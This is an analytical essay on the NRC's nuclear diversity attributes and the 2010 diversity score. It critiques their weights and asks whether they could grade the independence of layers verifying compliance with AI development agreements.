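# Nuclear diversity attributes as a way to grade the independence of AI verification layers

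## Common-cause failure, diversity and independence

Diversity attributes are categories that safety engineers use to describe how two systems differ, such as the physical quantity each system senses or the people who designed it. They come from US nuclear regulation, where analysts use them to judge whether a single fault could disable two safety systems together. Engineers call the failure of several systems through one shared cause a common-cause failure (CCF), or a "common-mode failure" in older documents. Agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence raise a similar concern, because proposals for verifying compliance rely on several layers of checking. These proposals tend to describe the layers as independent, but there is no agreed method for grading that claim. The nuclear attributes are an obvious candidate because nuclear engineers have already converted them into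 a numerical score.

The six diversity attributes and the score based on them come from separate reports. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), written by Preckshot for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1994, lists the attributes but contains no score. An analyst who follows it compares two systems under each attribute, then argues in words that they are or are not diverse. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007), by a team mostly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, added the score in 2010. Plant operators had tried to apply the older guidance but could not tell which combinations of differences would satisfy the regulator, so the team set out to determine how much diversity is enough.

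### Four identical channels

A reactor protection system shuts a reactor down before a foreseeable mishap, such as a turbine trip or the loss of outside electric power, can push the plant past its safety limits. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual, covers a design with four channels, each a chain of equipment that starts at a sensor and ends in a shutdown signal. Each channel compares its own reading, such as coolant pressure, with a set point. When the same quantity reaches its set point in two of the four channels, breakers open and cut the power to the control rod drives. The rods then drop into the core and shut down the reactor, according to another NRC text on a similar design.

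Using four channels and requiring two of them to trip the reactor lets the system tolerate a failed channel even while another is being tested. With a single sensor, a transmitter stuck at a safe-looking value prevents shutdown. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, one false reading stops the plant unnecessarily, and testing one channel leaves the plant with a single sensor. Three channels with a two-out-of-three rule can tolerate one channel that fails to trip or trips falsely. But operators test a channel in that arrangement by putting it in the tripped state, and then one more signal is enough to stop the plant. With a fourth channel, they can bypass the one under test and still have a working two-out-of-three system.

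All this is redundancy: having more than one system for the same task, whether or not the systems differ. Its arithmetic is very favourable as long as the channels fail independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each channel fails to respond to one demand in 100. The two-out-of-four system fails only if at least three channels fail together, which has probability

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004,

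or four in a million. Now give all four channels the same defect, one that disables them on one demand in 1,000. The system as a whole then fails about once in 1,000 demands, some 250 times as often as before, and a fifth or sixth identical channel would make almost no difference.

### Why software made the problem urgent

Preckshot attributes the earlier confidence in redundancy to the fact that shared causes of failure in analogue equipment, such as corrosion or premature wear, worked slowly. CCFs did still occur in hardware. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes one at the Salem plant, where the breakers that should have shut down the reactor all had unlubricated pivots. The springs were too weak to overcome the friction, so none of the breakers would trip on low voltage. In most hardware cases, though, small differences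 in manufacture, environment and use spread the failures out over time, so they looked like random breakdowns and the channels seldom failed together. Wyman and Johnson add that very good quality control can make simultaneous failures more likely, because it makes every unit alike, including in its flaws.

Redundant computers running the same program run into its errors more or less together, because every copy contains the same errors and receives nearly the same inputs at nearly the same time. At the Turkey Point nuclear plant, several redundant controllers ran a sequencer that had to respond when the plant needed its emergency diesel generators. The controllers tested themselves periodically and were supposed to stop the test if a real demand came. A bug kept them from doing so, and all of them were in self-test when the demand came. The plant's staff found the problem during a test, so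 it did no harm.

Testing will not reliably find every such error, because a complex program has too many possible states to try. Long service is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 that lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei in June 2020. The aircraft was left without ground spoilers, thrust reversers or automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it with manual braking about 30 feet short of the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another known case.

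In the 2010 NRC report, a CCF of this kind has two ingredients, a latent fault shared by several systems and a trigger that activates it in all of them at once. The fault may be in the requirements, the design or the installation. The trigger may be an operator's mistake, an unusual history of inputs, an electrical surge or a calendar date. Engineers can address either ingredient. For example, staggering the restarts of identical computers does not remove a fault that appears only after long running, but it makes the fault less likely to appear in all of them on the same day. Feeding each copy from a different sensor also helps a little, but Ashmore and colleagues point out that two working air data sensors on one aircraft are unlikely to give very different readings, so the copies will still receive similar inputs.

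### Terms

The International Atomic Energy Agency, as quoted in the 2010 NRC report, defines a CCF as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components from a single event or cause. Preckshot's definition is similarly broad and includes failures caused by severe environments, design errors, and mistakes in calibration and maintenance. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which staff use to review digital systems, applies the term more narrowly to failures caused by hidden design defects in active hardware, software or software-based logic. It also distinguishes between CCFs that stop a system from acting when it should and those that make it act when it should not. The broad definition is more useful for AI verification, where the shared cause could as easily be a person or a document as a piece of code.

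Diversity means using different systems for the same purpose so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. For example, a plant might power some of its emergency cooling pumps with electricity and others with steam (Wyman and Johnson). Since 1993, the NRC has required applicants to provide a diverse means of performing the same function, or a different one, wherever a postulated common-cause failure could disable a safety function. The applicant must also document why the same failure is unlikely to affect the diverse means.

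NRC staff who compiled a glossary of risk terms in 2013 reported no consensus on the meaning of defence in depth. Preckshot describes it as a concentric arrangement of barriers, all of which must fail before anyone is harmed. The classic barriers are the fuel cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment building. Successive lines of defence may be diverse, but they need not be, and a common-cause failure that affects several of them defeats the arrangement.

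### Three things called independence

Much of the confusion about layered safety comes from the word "independent", which people use for three different properties.

Independence sometimes means separation. An NRC description of redundant reactor instruments has them electrically isolated and physically separated, and two inspectorates with separate management are organisationally separate. Separation keeps a problem in one unit from spreading to the next, but it does not protect against a fault that both units contained from the start. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units, which ran in parallel with identical hardware and software. A numeric overflow caused the active unit to shut down after the backup had already shut down for the same reason, and the launcher was lost. Ashmore and colleagues use the case to show how little a second copy adds.

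Independence sometimes means difference in construction, which diversity provides. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and each program had to pass a set of acceptance tests. Although the programs were different and written separately, in a much larger round of tests they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ashmore and colleagues caution that student programs may be a poor guide to software from a rigorous engineering process. However, if the requirements are wrong, every version that meets them will be wrong in the same way, regardless of the programmers' skill.

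The third meaning is statistical. Two systems fail independently if the failure of one leaves the probability that the other fails unchanged:

P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails).

Two failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, and in a common-cause failure (CCF) they are not. Engineers separate systems and make them different in the hope of bringing them closer to independence. These two measures also depend on each other. Preckshot warns that diversity is no substitute for separation, and has the analyst assume that diverse parts which are not separated will fail together. Even two computers in different rooms can disrupt each other through a network cable. The 2010 NRC report accepts that no one can show with mathematical rigour that deliberate diversity makes failures independent, but considers the qualitative evidence of some benefit clear.

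### What the overlap is worth

Take two layers of checking, each of which misses 10% of violations. The share that escapes both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses).

Layer A misses 10% of violations, or 100 out of 1,000. Layer B could miss almost any share of those 100, and that share determines how many violations get past both layers.

| How the misses overlap | Of A's 100 misses, B also misses | Share of all violations that escape both |
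|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 10 | 1% |
| B misses half of what A misses | 50 | 5% |
| A and B miss the same cases | 100 | 10% |

Adding layer B cuts the number of undetected violations by a factor of ten in the first row and a factor of two in the second, but does not reduce it in the last. Yet layer B, tested alone, misses 100 of 1,000 violations in every row. In the second row, for instance, it misses 50 of the 100 violations that A misses and 50 of the 900 that A catches. Separate tests of the two layers, however thorough, therefore cannot distinguish these cases. Someone has to test both layers on the same violations or find some other reason to believe that their misses do not overlap.

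The result can also be better than 1%. If layer B missed only violations that layer A catches, no violation would escape both. A designer who chooses a second layer because it is strong where the first is weak is hoping that the two will miss fewer violations together than independent layers would.

### From reactors to AI verification

AI verification means checking claims about how someone develops or uses AI. A prover has accepted a rule, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a single model, and a verifier wants evidence that the prover is following it. The verifier may not be allowed to inspect everything, because data centres hold commercial and sometimes military secrets, so it combines several verification layers. One such layer is attestation, in which chips can produce signed statements about what they are or what software they run. Other layers might include network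 monitoring, on-site inspections and protection for employees who report violations. Some layers compare their findings with the prover's declaration, which is its own record of its chips, workloads or models. If the declaration omits a building full of chips, every layer that relies on the declaration can miss that building, however different the layers are otherwise.

Anyone who wants to grade a set of such layers with the nuclear method has to accept five premises:

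1. A fixed list of attributes can describe the differences between two systems.
2. An analyst can weight those differences and add them up.
3. A higher sum means fewer shared failures.
4. The attributes carry over from reactor protection to AI verification.
5. The attributes still work when the prover tries to cheat.

The first two could be true and the third false. The score would then measure how differently two systems are built but would not indicate how often they fail together. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC warns that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for a claim of adequate diversity.

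The fifth premise requires something that the 1994 method was not meant to provide. Preckshot lists the causes of CCF as harsh conditions, errors and their consequences. A prover, unlike a software bug, can choose when to act. If two layers together miss only 1% of possible violations, but the prover works out which ones, it can commit only those, and the actual detection rate is zero.

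## The diversity attributes in NUREG/CR-6303

Analysts use the six attributes in one step of a longer procedure, the diversity and defence-in-depth (D3) assessment. They suppose that a CCF has already disabled part of a plant's protection and work out whether the rest is enough. NRC staff first did this in 1979 for RESAR-414, a Westinghouse protection system, and other analysts adapted their approach to four more designs between 1991 and 1993. Preckshot, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then made the method general by removing the details specific to RESAR-414 and fitting the rest to a policy that the NRC had just adopted. Wyman and Johnson point out that the method is advisory, so applicants may use another.

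### The four-point position of 1993

In July 1993 the Commission that heads the NRC approved four requirements for applicants who propose digital protection systems:

1. Assess the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed instrumentation and control system, and show that it deals adequately with vulnerabilities to CCF.
2. Analyse each postulated CCF in combination with each event in the accident analysis of the plant's safety report, and show adequate diversity for each event.
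3. Provide the diverse means described earlier wherever a postulated CCF could disable a safety function, and document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
4. Provide displays and controls in the main control room with which operators can monitor and start critical safety functions by hand. These must be independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

The staff had proposed stricter requirements. According to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, the Commission reasoned that CCFs are beyond the events that a plant's designers must allow for. Applicants could therefore use best-estimate methods, which use realistic assumptions instead of the deliberately pessimistic ones in ordinary accident analysis. The Commission also dropped a proposed requirement that the manual controls be "safety grade" and reduced much of the staff's remaining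 detail on them to general guidance.

An applicant has to show "adequate" diversity and explain why a failure is "unlikely" to affect the backup, but the four points define neither word. Preckshot's attributes can be used to structure that explanation.

### Dividing the system into blocks

A protection system has too many parts for an analyst to consider every way each could fail, so the analyst represents it as a set of blocks. A block is the smallest part of the system whose internal failures the analyst can credibly assume will not spread to other equipment, except through the signals it sends out. Typical blocks are a computer, a local network or an industrial controller. A block can consist of hardware alone but never of software alone, because a defect in one small routine can make the whole machine that runs it fail.

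Engineers know fairly well how to stop physical faults from spreading by separating the equipment, isolating and shielding it electrically, and giving it separate power supplies. Logical faults are harder to contain. A computer can fail because another computer sends it data it cannot handle, or because data it is waiting for never arrive. Preckshot therefore looks for one-way communication, no shared memory, checks on all incoming data, and software that keeps working whatever happens on the network. He is sceptical of claims that an operating system keeps two programs on one computer separate, since the separation is then no more reliable than the operating system. If a failure can travel backwards through a connection, the analyst has drawn the boundary in the wrong place and has to merge the blocks.

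Wyman and Johnson explain that large blocks make the analysis simple but much too harsh, because each assumed failure removes a lot of equipment at once. With very small blocks, the analysis takes unreasonably long.

### Six attributes and their criteria

Two computers in separate rooms may be separate blocks and still contain the same defect. The analyst compares them on the six attributes to judge whether they are likely to fail together. Each attribute has several diversity criteria, or specific kinds of difference, which NUREG/CR-6303 lists in decreasing order of effect.

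| Attribute | Criteria, strongest first | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Design: different approaches to the same or a similar problem | Different technologies; different approaches within one technology; different architecture, meaning the arrangement and connection of components | An analogue trip unit backs up a digital one |
| Equipment: different equipment for similar safety functions | Different manufacturers of fundamentally different designs; same manufacturer of fundamentally different designs; different manufacturers of the same design; different versions of the same design | Two trip computers use processors with different architectures |
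| Functional: different physical functions with overlapping safety effects | Different underlying mechanism; different purpose, function, control logic or means of actuation; different response time | One system inserts control rods, and another injects boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| Human: different people in the design, building and upkeep of the systems | Different design companies; different management teams in one company; different designers, engineers or programmers; different testers, installers or certifiers | Different technicians calibrate the redundant sets of instruments |
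| Signal: different measured quantities, any of which can reveal the problem | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects; different quantities sensed by the same effect; the same quantity sensed by another set of similar sensors | In a boiling water reactor, one unit watches pressure and another watches neutron flux, which rises in a pressure surge |
| Software: different programs for the same safety goal | Different program structure, logic and algorithms; steps that run at different times or in another order; different operating system; different programming language | Two separately designed programs calculate when to trip the reactor |

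For computers, Preckshot adds four kinds of difference under equipment: processor architecture, processor chip version, circuit board design, and bus structure (the internal wiring through which the boards exchange data).

NUREG/CR-6303 ranks the criteria because differences under the same heading can offer very unequal protection. For example, two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above the same design from two manufacturers. Different manufacturer names are weak evidence of diversity, since many computers use the same chips, and two suppliers may even relabel and sell the same circuit board. Programming language comes last under software because modern languages offer much the same features and have little effect on a program's algorithms or timing. Management matters most under human diversity because managers control the engineers' resources and work culture.

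These are reasons for an order, but Preckshot supplies no measurements to support it. The ranking also doesn't show how much stronger one criterion is than the next. Different technologies might be slightly better than different architectures, or a hundred times better, and the list would look the same. A numerical score, such as the 2010 one, therefore needs another source for the size of these differences.

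Some differences that look substantial on a drawing help very little. Designers of relay systems used to claim "aspect" diversity when one device tripped the reactor by switching on and another by switching off, but experience showed that this helped less than they had supposed. In a digital system, a programmer can produce the same difference by adding a single instruction that inverts the signal. Seeking diversity can also reduce quality. Preckshot warns that an outside company with little experience of nuclear protection may be certain to produce something different, but may also make fundamental errors that an experienced team would avoid.

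### Combining the attributes

Preckshot does not rank the attributes and says that which matters most depends on the situation. In his examples, an analyst can easily accept a non-digital system as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems with different computers from different manufacturers also qualify if they have some functional and signal diversity, or some software diversity. If the same developer supplies both systems on similar equipment, the analyst would probably need to find software diversity and either functional or signal diversity.

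Adding points across attributes does not fit the rules in these comparisons, because a surplus under one attribute can hide a gap under another. For two similar systems from one developer, for example, different software is probably necessary, and a very strong difference in signals does not make up for its absence. The attributes also overlap. A different processor architecture forces programmers to use different compilers and other supporting programs, so one purchasing decision produces differences under both equipment and software. Preckshot presents the six headings as a convenience and notes that they are not independent. An analyst who counts them separately may therefore count one difference twice.

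Opinions also differ on which attributes are strongest. Preckshot considers a difference in technology the clearest distinction between two systems, whereas Wyman and Johnson consider functional and signal diversity particularly strong. According to the 2010 NRC report, which distinguishes between the ways each attribute can help, only functional and signal diversity change the purpose a system serves. This gives some protection against mistaken requirements, which may be why Wyman and Johnson rate them so highly.

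Two completed analyses that Preckshot reproduces show how much judgement this leaves to the analyst. In both, the analysts treated subsystems as diverse if they sensed different quantities and combined them with different logic. The subsystems shared an operating system, which Preckshot says can cause a CCF even when the programs running on it are different. The analysts excluded it as a separate cause because the vendor had described it as simple and because the subsystems would make different demands on it. They added that this reasoning would not hold for a complex operating system that runs several tasks at once. A stricter analyst could reasonably have found fewer diverse blocks in the same design.

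### Supposing that the blocks fail

The analyst treats blocks as identical unless the chance that a CCF affects them together is acceptably low. The analyst then takes each set of identical blocks in turn and assumes that all of them fail at once. Failures count as simultaneous if the others occur before anyone finds and repairs the first.

The analyst assumes that all outputs of the failed blocks take the most harmful credible values, whatever the inputs, and does not need to know what went wrong inside. For example, a unit that should send a trip signal does not send one, and the timer that should detect a dead computer keeps receiving signals that the computer is running. Built-in diagnostics find only the malfunctions their programmers anticipated. The remaining blocks work correctly but respond to any false signals that reach them. The analyst then asks, for each event in the safety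 report, which equipment would still respond.

A hypothetical plant has two redundant trip channels, A and B, either of which can shut down the reactor. Each channel has its own sensors for coolant pressure and neutron flux, but both use the same model of computer and run the same program. A backup system, built by another company from analogue electronics, measures the water level in the steam generators, where coolant from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. The backup trips the reactor through its own breaker.

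Computers A and B are alike under every attribute, so the analyst treats them as identical. The backup differs from them in technology, manufacturer, design company and signal, and it has no software, so it is diverse. The analyst then considers two events. In the first, the pumps stop supplying water to the steam generators, so the water level falls and the coolant pressure rises. In the second, the control rods withdraw by mistake, which raises the neutron flux and later the pressure but has little effect on the water level.

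| What fails | Water supply stops | Control rods withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Computers A and B | Backup trips on low water level | Nothing trips the reactor |
| Pressure sensors in A and B | Backup trips on low water level | A and B trip on high flux |
| Flux sensors in A and B | A and B trip on high pressure | A and B trip later, on high pressure |
| Backup | A and B trip on high pressure | A and B trip on high flux |

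The backup is about as different from the computers as equipment can be, yet the plant has no automatic protection if the computers fail while the rods are withdrawing. The analyst could use the attributes to determine which blocks fail together in each row, but had to work out how the plant would behave to fill in the other two columns. Connecting a neutron flux sensor to the backup would fill the empty place in the first row, but listing more differences between the backup and the computers would not.

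The applicant has other options. Preckshot allows the analyst to count on operators shutting down the reactor by hand if the CCF does not affect their controls or displays and they have enough information and time, including time to notice and correct a mistake. A realistic calculation might also show that the consequences remain acceptable without a trip. For a mishap expected during the plant's life, the radiation dose must stay below 10% of a regulatory limit and the boundary that holds the coolant under pressure must remain intact. For a rarer accident, the full limit applies, and the containment must also survive. Finally, the applicant may leave a vulnerability in place and document the justification.

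For a real plant, the analyst completes such a chart for each of some 20 or 30 events. Preckshot's sample chart for a pressurised water reactor has a column for each failed sensor or block. In one column, a group of trip computers has failed, but the reactor still trips on high water level in a steam generator or on high neutron flux. In another, the subsystem that passes on trip signals from several sources has failed, and the automatic trip fails with it. Filling in the columns may require new simulations, because the safety report normally assumes that the first trip signal works, and its curves may not show whether a second quantity would have reached its set point.

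The analysis extends beyond the trip system. Preckshot divides a plant's instrumentation into four echelons of defence: the control system used in normal operation, the reactor trip system, the system that starts emergency cooling and similar equipment, and the displays and controls that operators use. If the control system and the trip system share a sensor, a false reading may lead the control system to disturb the reactor and also keep the trip system from detecting the disturbance. But the control system may also be able to contain a disturbance after the trip computers have failed. A lack of diversity between two blocks may then be tolerable, because a different echelon can contain the disturbance.

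Accident conditions can distort what working sensors measure. Nobody can list all these distortions in advance, so NUREG/CR-6303 relies on signal diversity to give the plant another way to detect the accident.

### Why applicants fell back on human diversity

When plant operators began to replace analogue safety systems with digital ones, they were unsure which combinations of attributes would satisfy the regulator, and the NRC staff had no documented guidance either. According to the foreword to the 2010 NRC report, the operators' analyses typically concluded that human diversity was the attribute they could apply with the least regulatory uncertainty.

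This is odd because Preckshot considered the importance of human diversity the hardest of the six to assess. The foreword does not explain why it seemed the safest claim. A plausible reason is that a company can document separate design teams with contracts and staff lists, but must defend a claim about different algorithms on technical grounds. If so, the applicants chose the difference that was easiest to prove, which may not be the one that prevents the most failures.

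The number of possible combinations made the gap in the guidance worse. Suppose that an analyst records only the strongest criterion that two systems meet under each attribute, or records that they meet none. Three of the attributes have three criteria and three have four, which gives

4³ × 5³ = 8,000

possible results. Preckshot's three comparisons cover a small part of that range, and he hedges the last of them with "probably". Two reviewers could agree on every difference between a pair of systems and still disagree about whether the differences were enough.

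### Seven attributes and 25 criteria

The team behind the 2010 NRC report kept Preckshot's criteria but regrouped them under seven attributes:

| Attribute in 2010 | Number of criteria | Where the criteria stood in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | Design |
| Equipment manufacturer | 4 | Equipment, main list |
| Logic processing equipment | 4 | Equipment, additional details for computers |
| Functional | 3 | Functional |
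| Life-cycle | 4 | Human |
| Logic | 4 | Software |
| Signal | 3 | Signal |

The main 1994 lists contain 21 criteria, and four additional details for computers bring the total to 25. The team reworded several criteria but did not add a new kind of difference.

It split the equipment attribute in two to separate a machine's manufacturer from the parts that carry out its logic. Two manufacturers may use the same processor, and one manufacturer may sell machines with different processors. The split also affects the score, because each attribute has its own weight.

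The life-cycle attribute concerns the mistakes that people make while they design, build, test and maintain a system, and how different people may avoid making the same ones. The team changed its name from "human" to "life-cycle" because readers could take human diversity to mean employing different plant operators or having a person back up a machine.

"Software" became "logic" because a protection system may carry out its functions without running a program in the usual sense. Engineers can configure a programmable logic device, such as a field-programmable gate array, to perform a function directly in hardware, and analogue modules use electronic circuits. The broader heading lets an analyst compare either of these with a conventional processor. For the same reason, "different operating system" became "different runtime environment", and "different computer language" became "different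 functional representation", which also covers functions expressed as circuits.

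## How well the score is founded in nuclear regulation

The NRC commissioned and published the diversity score, but its staff do not accept a high score as sufficient evidence that two systems are diverse. The analyst works out the score on a worksheet in the 2010 NRC report. Each criterion has a diversity criterion effectiveness (DCE) weight based on its rank in the 1994 list. Each attribute has a diversity attribute effectiveness (DAE) weight, which the team based on a survey of strategies from nuclear plants, other industries, and research and regulatory bodies. The more often those strategies used an attribute, the higher its weight. For every difference between two systems, the analyst multiplies the two weights. The analyst then adds up the products, multiplies the total by 100 and divides it by 271, the mean for the surveyed strategies. The result is the normalised score, for which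 the suggested threshold is 1.0. This arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to establish whether the weights, the addition and the threshold have any basis.

### The regulator's caution

The NRC's warning that the method "has not been benchmarked" appears in the same words in the 2024 guidance and in the previous revision, of January 2021. Benchmarking a score would mean comparing it with an independent measure, such as how often pairs of systems with different scores have failed together. The 2010 NRC report mentions a benchmark in another sense. The team used a generic Westinghouse backup system, which acts if the control rods fail to drop, as a comparison for the method. Scoring another design on the same worksheet shows how it compares with the other designs on that worksheet, but not whether the worksheet measures protection against CCF.

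In 2021 the NRC still referred its reviewers to the attributes for judging whether a system had enough diversity. They could use Preckshot's 25 criteria and the combinations recommended in the 2010 report. For example, if a plant carried out each safety function in two divisions with different digital technologies, the reviewer was to look for an analysis that reflected both reports. The corresponding part of the NRC's 2024 guidance omits this passage and lists the 2010 report only among the relevant documents and references. The NRC says it revised the guidance in response to a new policy and does not mention the deletion. Applicants can still use both reports, but reviewers no longer have the same explicit instruction to look for them.

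The staff have also avoided saying how much diversity is enough. Ken Scarola, of Nuclear Automation Engineering, asked them to define "adequate diversity" in the 2021 revision. He proposed that diversity is adequate if it keeps a design defect from being triggered in both systems at once, even when both contain it. The staff declined in the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*, because acceptance criteria without a fixed definition would leave more room for the nuances of individual systems. They did value the survey behind the score, and pointed to the 2010 report as a source of international experience when another commenter complained that the guidance cited only American documents.

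### Alternatives to a diverse backup

Before the policy changed, the NRC staff told Scarola that sufficient diversity and testability were the only design attributes they had approved for ruling out a common-cause failure. Testing counts only if the applicant tries every possible combination and sequence of inputs.

In May 2023 the Commission gave applicants more options for addressing a postulated CCF. Its decision, SRM-SECY-22-0076, which the NRC quotes in the 2024 guidance, keeps the four-point structure of 1993. But applicants can now show that other design techniques prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure is not risk significant, meaning that it adds very little to the plant's overall risk. They must provide a diverse means only if the failure is risk significant and they cannot show that their other measures are adequate. The staff had asked for this flexibility in August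 2022, including the option to omit a diverse automatic backup.

An applicant who takes the risk-informed route needs a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often a combination of mishaps and failures would damage the reactor core. The analyst runs the model once assuming the CCF never happens, and again assuming it certainly happens or giving it a conservative probability below 1. If the CCF adds less than one case of core damage per million years of operation and less than one large early release of radioactivity per ten million years, it is not risk significant, and standard design and verification processes are enough.

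Suppose, with invented figures, that a mishap calls on the digital system once in 1,000 years, and that the plant's other defences fail to cope with one such mishap in 10,000. If the digital system always fails, the added frequency of core damage is

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 per year,

or a tenth of the limit. If the other defences fail in one case in 100, the result is ten times the limit, and the applicant has to provide a diverse means or justify some other measure.

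An analyst who assumes that two systems will fail together does not need to know how likely that is. This helps because the NRC staff hold that traditional design analysis cannot predict that likelihood. A diversity score could support a probability below 1 if it were known to track the likelihood. The staff require a technical basis for any such probability, but they do not suggest the score as one.

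### What a claim of diversity has to show

Applicants can still argue that a digital system contains enough diversity to rule out a CCF without further analysis. The NRC asks reviewers to check five conditions:

- Each diverse part can perform every safety function by itself, and the differences between the parts are also enough to deal with unwanted actions.
- The parts do not rely on common components and are not vulnerable to the same CCFs.
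- The parts share no power supply, memory or other resource whose failure could disable a safety function or put the plant in a condition that it cannot reasonably mitigate. They also share no engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.
- Each part is reliable and available in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
- Periodic checks confirm that each part still works.

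A system has to meet all five conditions, so a strength cannot offset a weakness as it can in the score. None of the score's 25 criteria covers a shared power supply or maintenance tool, so two systems could score well above 1.0 and still fail this review. The conditions also leave part of the problem unsolved, because an applicant must show that the parts are not vulnerable to the same failures, and the NRC does not prescribe how to measure this.

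### From ranks to weights

The 2010 NRC report derives the DCE weights by spacing the 1994 ranks evenly. Three criteria under one attribute receive weights of 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167, and four receive 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The team defends the order of the criteria by saying that regulators and industry had accepted it since 1994. No one had revised it in more than a decade of use, and the team concludes that experience had shown it to be appropriate. But plant operators usually relied on human diversity, as described earlier, so the rankings under design, signal and software probably had little practical use in those years. They may have gone unrevised only because few people had reason to question them.

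The even spacing between weights is less well defended. Preckshot did not treat any two neighbouring criteria as equally effective, so the team argues that their weights should differ. It considers uniform steps acceptable because it applied them equally to every design. This makes the scoring consistent, but the weights could still be wrong.

The spacing can change which of two designs scores higher. In one design, the two systems measure different quantities through different physical effects, which meets the strongest signal criterion. In the other, they measure different quantities through the same effect and also have separate sets of similar sensors, which meets the two weaker criteria. The table compares the totals within the signal attribute under the 2010 spacing and two invented alternatives, all of which keep Preckshot's order.

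| Ratio of the three weights | Strongest criterion only | Two weaker criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 2 : 1 (used in 2010) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 4 : 3 : 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The tie in the first row is therefore a product of the spacing.

### Frequency of use as a measure of effectiveness

The DAE weights are supposed to reflect practical experience. The NRC team reasons that engineers in other countries and industries chose design differences in response to failures that had occurred or that they considered possible. Designs also change over time, so the combinations now in use should be the ones that worked. On this view, a frequently used attribute is probably effective.

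However, the calculation uses no failure records, and engineers choose attributes partly for reasons other than effectiveness. The team recognised this when it left spacecraft and aircraft out of the weighting. Limits on size and mass had restricted the designers' options, so the attributes they did not use were not necessarily ineffective. But cost and regulation also restrict designers' options for railways and power plants. A survey of US applications, for example, would have given human diversity a high weight for a reason unrelated to how many failures it prevents.

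The sample has two further limits. The team excluded three sources that did not rely on diversity to deal with CCF, among them an Austrian railway system and the Dukovany nuclear plant. This makes sense for a survey of how people use diversity, but it leaves no comparison group to show whether diversity helped. Several of the remaining entries are research findings or regulatory positions from other countries, which may be good advice but are not operating experience. The calculation weights each of them the same as a working plant.

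The team also seems to have counted inherent differences, which normally follow from some other choice. It mentions excluding them only when explaining the weight for design, where they would have caused double counting. For example, all 15 surveyed strategies have different designers, engineers or programmers, a difference the team treats as inherent in each combination it recommends. If such differences count as uses, part of an attribute's popularity comes from differences that nobody chose for their effectiveness.

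Frequency affects the score only through the attribute as a whole, which produces some strange results. None of the 15 strategies used different versions of a processor within the same architecture. An analyst who finds this difference still adds

0.3 × 0.644 × 100 = 19 points

before normalisation. Different designers, which all 15 strategies used, add only 14.

Design has the highest attribute weight, 1.000, partly because the team counted only one design criterion as available to each system. For most attributes, the team divided the number of uses by the number of strategies multiplied by the number of criteria that one system could use together. The divisor for design was therefore 15, and 15 uses gave a weight of exactly 1. This adjustment is reasonable because designers would otherwise lose credit for not combining mutually exclusive alternatives. But nine of the 15 uses were of different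 architectures, the weakest design criterion, and only three were of different technologies. Different technologies still get 50 points, more than any other criterion, because of an attribute weight based mainly on a weaker kind of difference.

### Adding attributes that depend on each other

The NRC team assumes that designers choose each attribute more or less independently of the others. In its view, each attribute addresses particular types of failure better than the others generally can. It treats the attributes as separate degrees of freedom and does not require their weights to add up to 1.

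If this defence is right, points for logic or equipment cannot make up for missing signal diversity, so the defence undermines the case it is meant to make for adding the points. A checklist with a minimum for each attribute would fit the argument better than a sum.

The assumption also conflicts with the main part of the report, where the team groups its recommended combinations by technology because the choice of technology strongly affects most of the other attributes. Inherent credit depends on that connection. When an analyst marks two systems as using different technologies, the worksheet also adds points for the differences that normally follow under several other headings.

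The size of this effect is easy to calculate, although the following total is not in the 2010 report. Suppose an analyst marks only "different technologies", then gives credit for every criterion that the report's summary table marks as inherent in that choice.

| Attribute | Criteria credited | Sum of DCE weights | DAE weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies; different architectures | 0.667 | 1.000 | 66.7 |
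| Logic processing equipment | Different processing architecture, component integration and data flow | 0.700 | 0.644 | 45.1 |
| Functional | Different underlying mechanism | 0.500 | 0.600 | 30.0 |
| Life-cycle | Different designers; different testers or installers | 0.300 | 0.683 | 20.5 |
| Logic | All four criteria | 1.000 | 0.733 | 73.3 |
| Total | | | | 236 |

The normalised score is 236 ÷ 271 = 0.87. The text of the NRC summary also lists equipment manufacturer among the attributes the choice contributes to, although the table has no inherent mark there. If the analyst adds credit for fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer, five attributes besides design receive inherent credit and the total rises to 243, or 0.90. In either case, the difference the analyst actually marked accounts for only 50 points.

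A high score for different technologies is defensible, and Preckshot would probably have agreed with it, but the total can hide a lack of diversity elsewhere. Suppose the plant buys its analogue backup from another company, which both designs and manufactures it. This adds 27 points under life-cycle and 10 under equipment manufacturer, bringing the total to 273, or 1.01. The pair now passes the threshold even if both systems measure the same quantities. The total also wouldn't reveal a gap like the one in the hypothetical plant described earlier, where the backup cannot detect a withdrawal of the control rods.

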